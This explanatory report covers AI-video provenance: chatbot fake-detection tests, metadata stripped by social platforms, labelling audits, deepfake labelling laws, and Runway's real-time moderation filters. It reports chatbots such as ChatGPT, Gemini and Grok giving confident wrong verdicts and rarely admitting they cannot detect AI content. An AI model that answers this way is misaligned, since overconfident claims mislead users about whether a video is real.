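NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, because the user would not have learned that the video was fake. It did not test any genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show which chatbot is best at telling real videos from fake ones.

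Still, the wrong answers were often confident. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Grok used the watermark on a different clip to attribute the footage to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT can't determine whether something is AI-generated, but didn't explain why the chatbot rarely tells users this.

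Gemini did much better with Google's own images, though NewsGuard tried only five. It recognised all of them, even without their visible marks, because Google had also put a hidden SynthID watermark in them.

### What happens to the metadata

Users could accidentally remove the C2PA metadata from a Sora video when saving it from the website. In a quick test for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that one ordinary way of saving a video kept the metadata and another lost it.

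Social platforms then removed the C2PA metadata from files that still had it. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a Sora video, confirmed that it had the metadata, and posted it to eight platforms using their default settings. None kept the metadata or let users see it. Only YouTube added any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". The Post tested only one clip, but all eight platforms failed in the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several social platforms, help lead the coalition behind C2PA.

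Larger audits produced more mixed results. In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 516 AI-made images and videos that it had posted to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but no others.

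Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

Much of the remaining problem was that companies used different technical formats. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a metadata standard for news photos, explains the mismatch in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Meta marked its AI images with IPTC metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Instagram apparently read IPTC metadata but not C2PA. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, but in different versions, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

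LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's material in that audit, which Indicator published on 18 March 2026, six days before OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The result was a clear improvement on The Washington Post's test five months earlier, although Indicator found that it could also depend on the device used for the upload. Platforms can only read metadata that is still in the file, so a clip that had already lost its metadata would not be labelled this way.

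### What could OpenAI trace?

When NewsGuard asked what OpenAI was doing about false videos, Felix mentioned the watermark, the metadata and the company's internal search tools. These tools compare the pictures and sound of a clip with Sora's records, so they might work even after someone has removed every label. Felix did not answer a question about how easily people could remove the watermark.

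Suppose the colleague from the office party finds the video of himself on Instagram, with no watermark or metadata. OpenAI could probably match it to the original and identify the account that made it. It could then delete the original and close the account, but it can't remove or label the copy on Instagram. The colleague can't run the search himself, so someone has to suspect the clip and send it to OpenAI first, and by then his coworkers may all have seen it.

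A statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* argues that OpenAI gave journalists and civil society groups no practical detection tools, although they are often the first to check a suspicious video. OpenAI may have feared that a public search tool would help people test which edits defeat it, but it could have reduced that risk by limiting access to established fact-checkers.

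Sora's closure may also leave OpenAI unable to trace Sora clips that are still circulating. The company said it would eventually delete the videos left on its servers, but it does not appear to have said whether it would keep the records that the search tools need to trace them.

### Labelling laws in December 2026

The Sora app closed before the main labelling rules in the European Union and California took effect. They now apply to its competitors.

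The EU has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, and AI companies must put machine-readable marks in the material their systems generate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the US law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that companies with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. This extension covered Gemini Omni Flash, which Google launched in May.

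The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. People don't have to label material they published before the rules applied, so old Sora clips can stay as they are.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by early August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that don't sign can use other methods, but they should be able to explain how those methods meet the legal requirements.

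California's law has applied since the same day, 2 August. It covers companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Only public authorities can enforce the law, so the colleague could not sue under it.

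Ten days after the law took effect, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from 13 companies and found only six, though the law may not cover all 13. It fooled five of the six, and a detector that is easy to fool gives users little of the protection that California intended.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect provenance data and show users whether something is AI-made, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. This addresses the failure The Washington Post found, but it won't help when the uploader has already removed the data.

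China has had broader rules since 1 September 2025. AI companies must add both visible and hidden labels, and platforms must check for them and add a warning to anything that is unlabelled or that they suspect is AI-made, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Sept. 2)* (2025). Platforms could therefore catch clips without any marks, which the Californian rule can't do, but this depends on their detectors, and a poor detector would put warnings on genuine videos too. 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) reports that since September 2026 China has also required a notice in every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a type of very short serial.

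China's regulator has been active. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts. The totals don't show how many cases involved labelling failures, because the campaign also covered false information, violent material, impersonation and harm to minors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that the regulator sanctioned Jianying for labelling violations. Jianying is the ByteDance app through which Seedance 2.0 first reached the public.

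### Filtering video while people watch

With an ordinary video generator, the company can check the whole clip before anyone sees it. Live generation removes that safeguard, because the user watches each part of the video as the model makes it. The video company Runway described its plan for this problem on 16 September 2026, in an article by McDowell (2026), *Moderation in Real Time*. It works in three steps:

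1. A fast filter checks the user's request before generation begins.
2. While the video plays, the system sends frames to a second filter, which stops the stream if it finds forbidden material.
3. A final check examines the whole video before the user can download or share it.

The second filter has to be fast and accurate. Runway uses a model with 25.2 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but only 3.8 billion are active at a time. The model therefore has much of the capability of a large model and runs nearly as fast as a small one. The check takes less than half a second on average, so at 24 frames per second, the user could see about 12 frames of forbidden material before the stream stops.

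In Runway's tests, the first filter caught most of the worst requests. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and some produced brief glimpses of nudity before the second filter reacted. Runway published no error rates for either filter. The checks take half a second on average, so some may take longer.

A short delay probably does little harm when only the person who typed the request is watching, but it would matter more if a large audience were watching the same stream. The frame check is also poorly suited to detecting false news, since every frame of a fake broadcast can look harmless. The final check could catch such a video and block the download, but by then the user could have recorded the screen.
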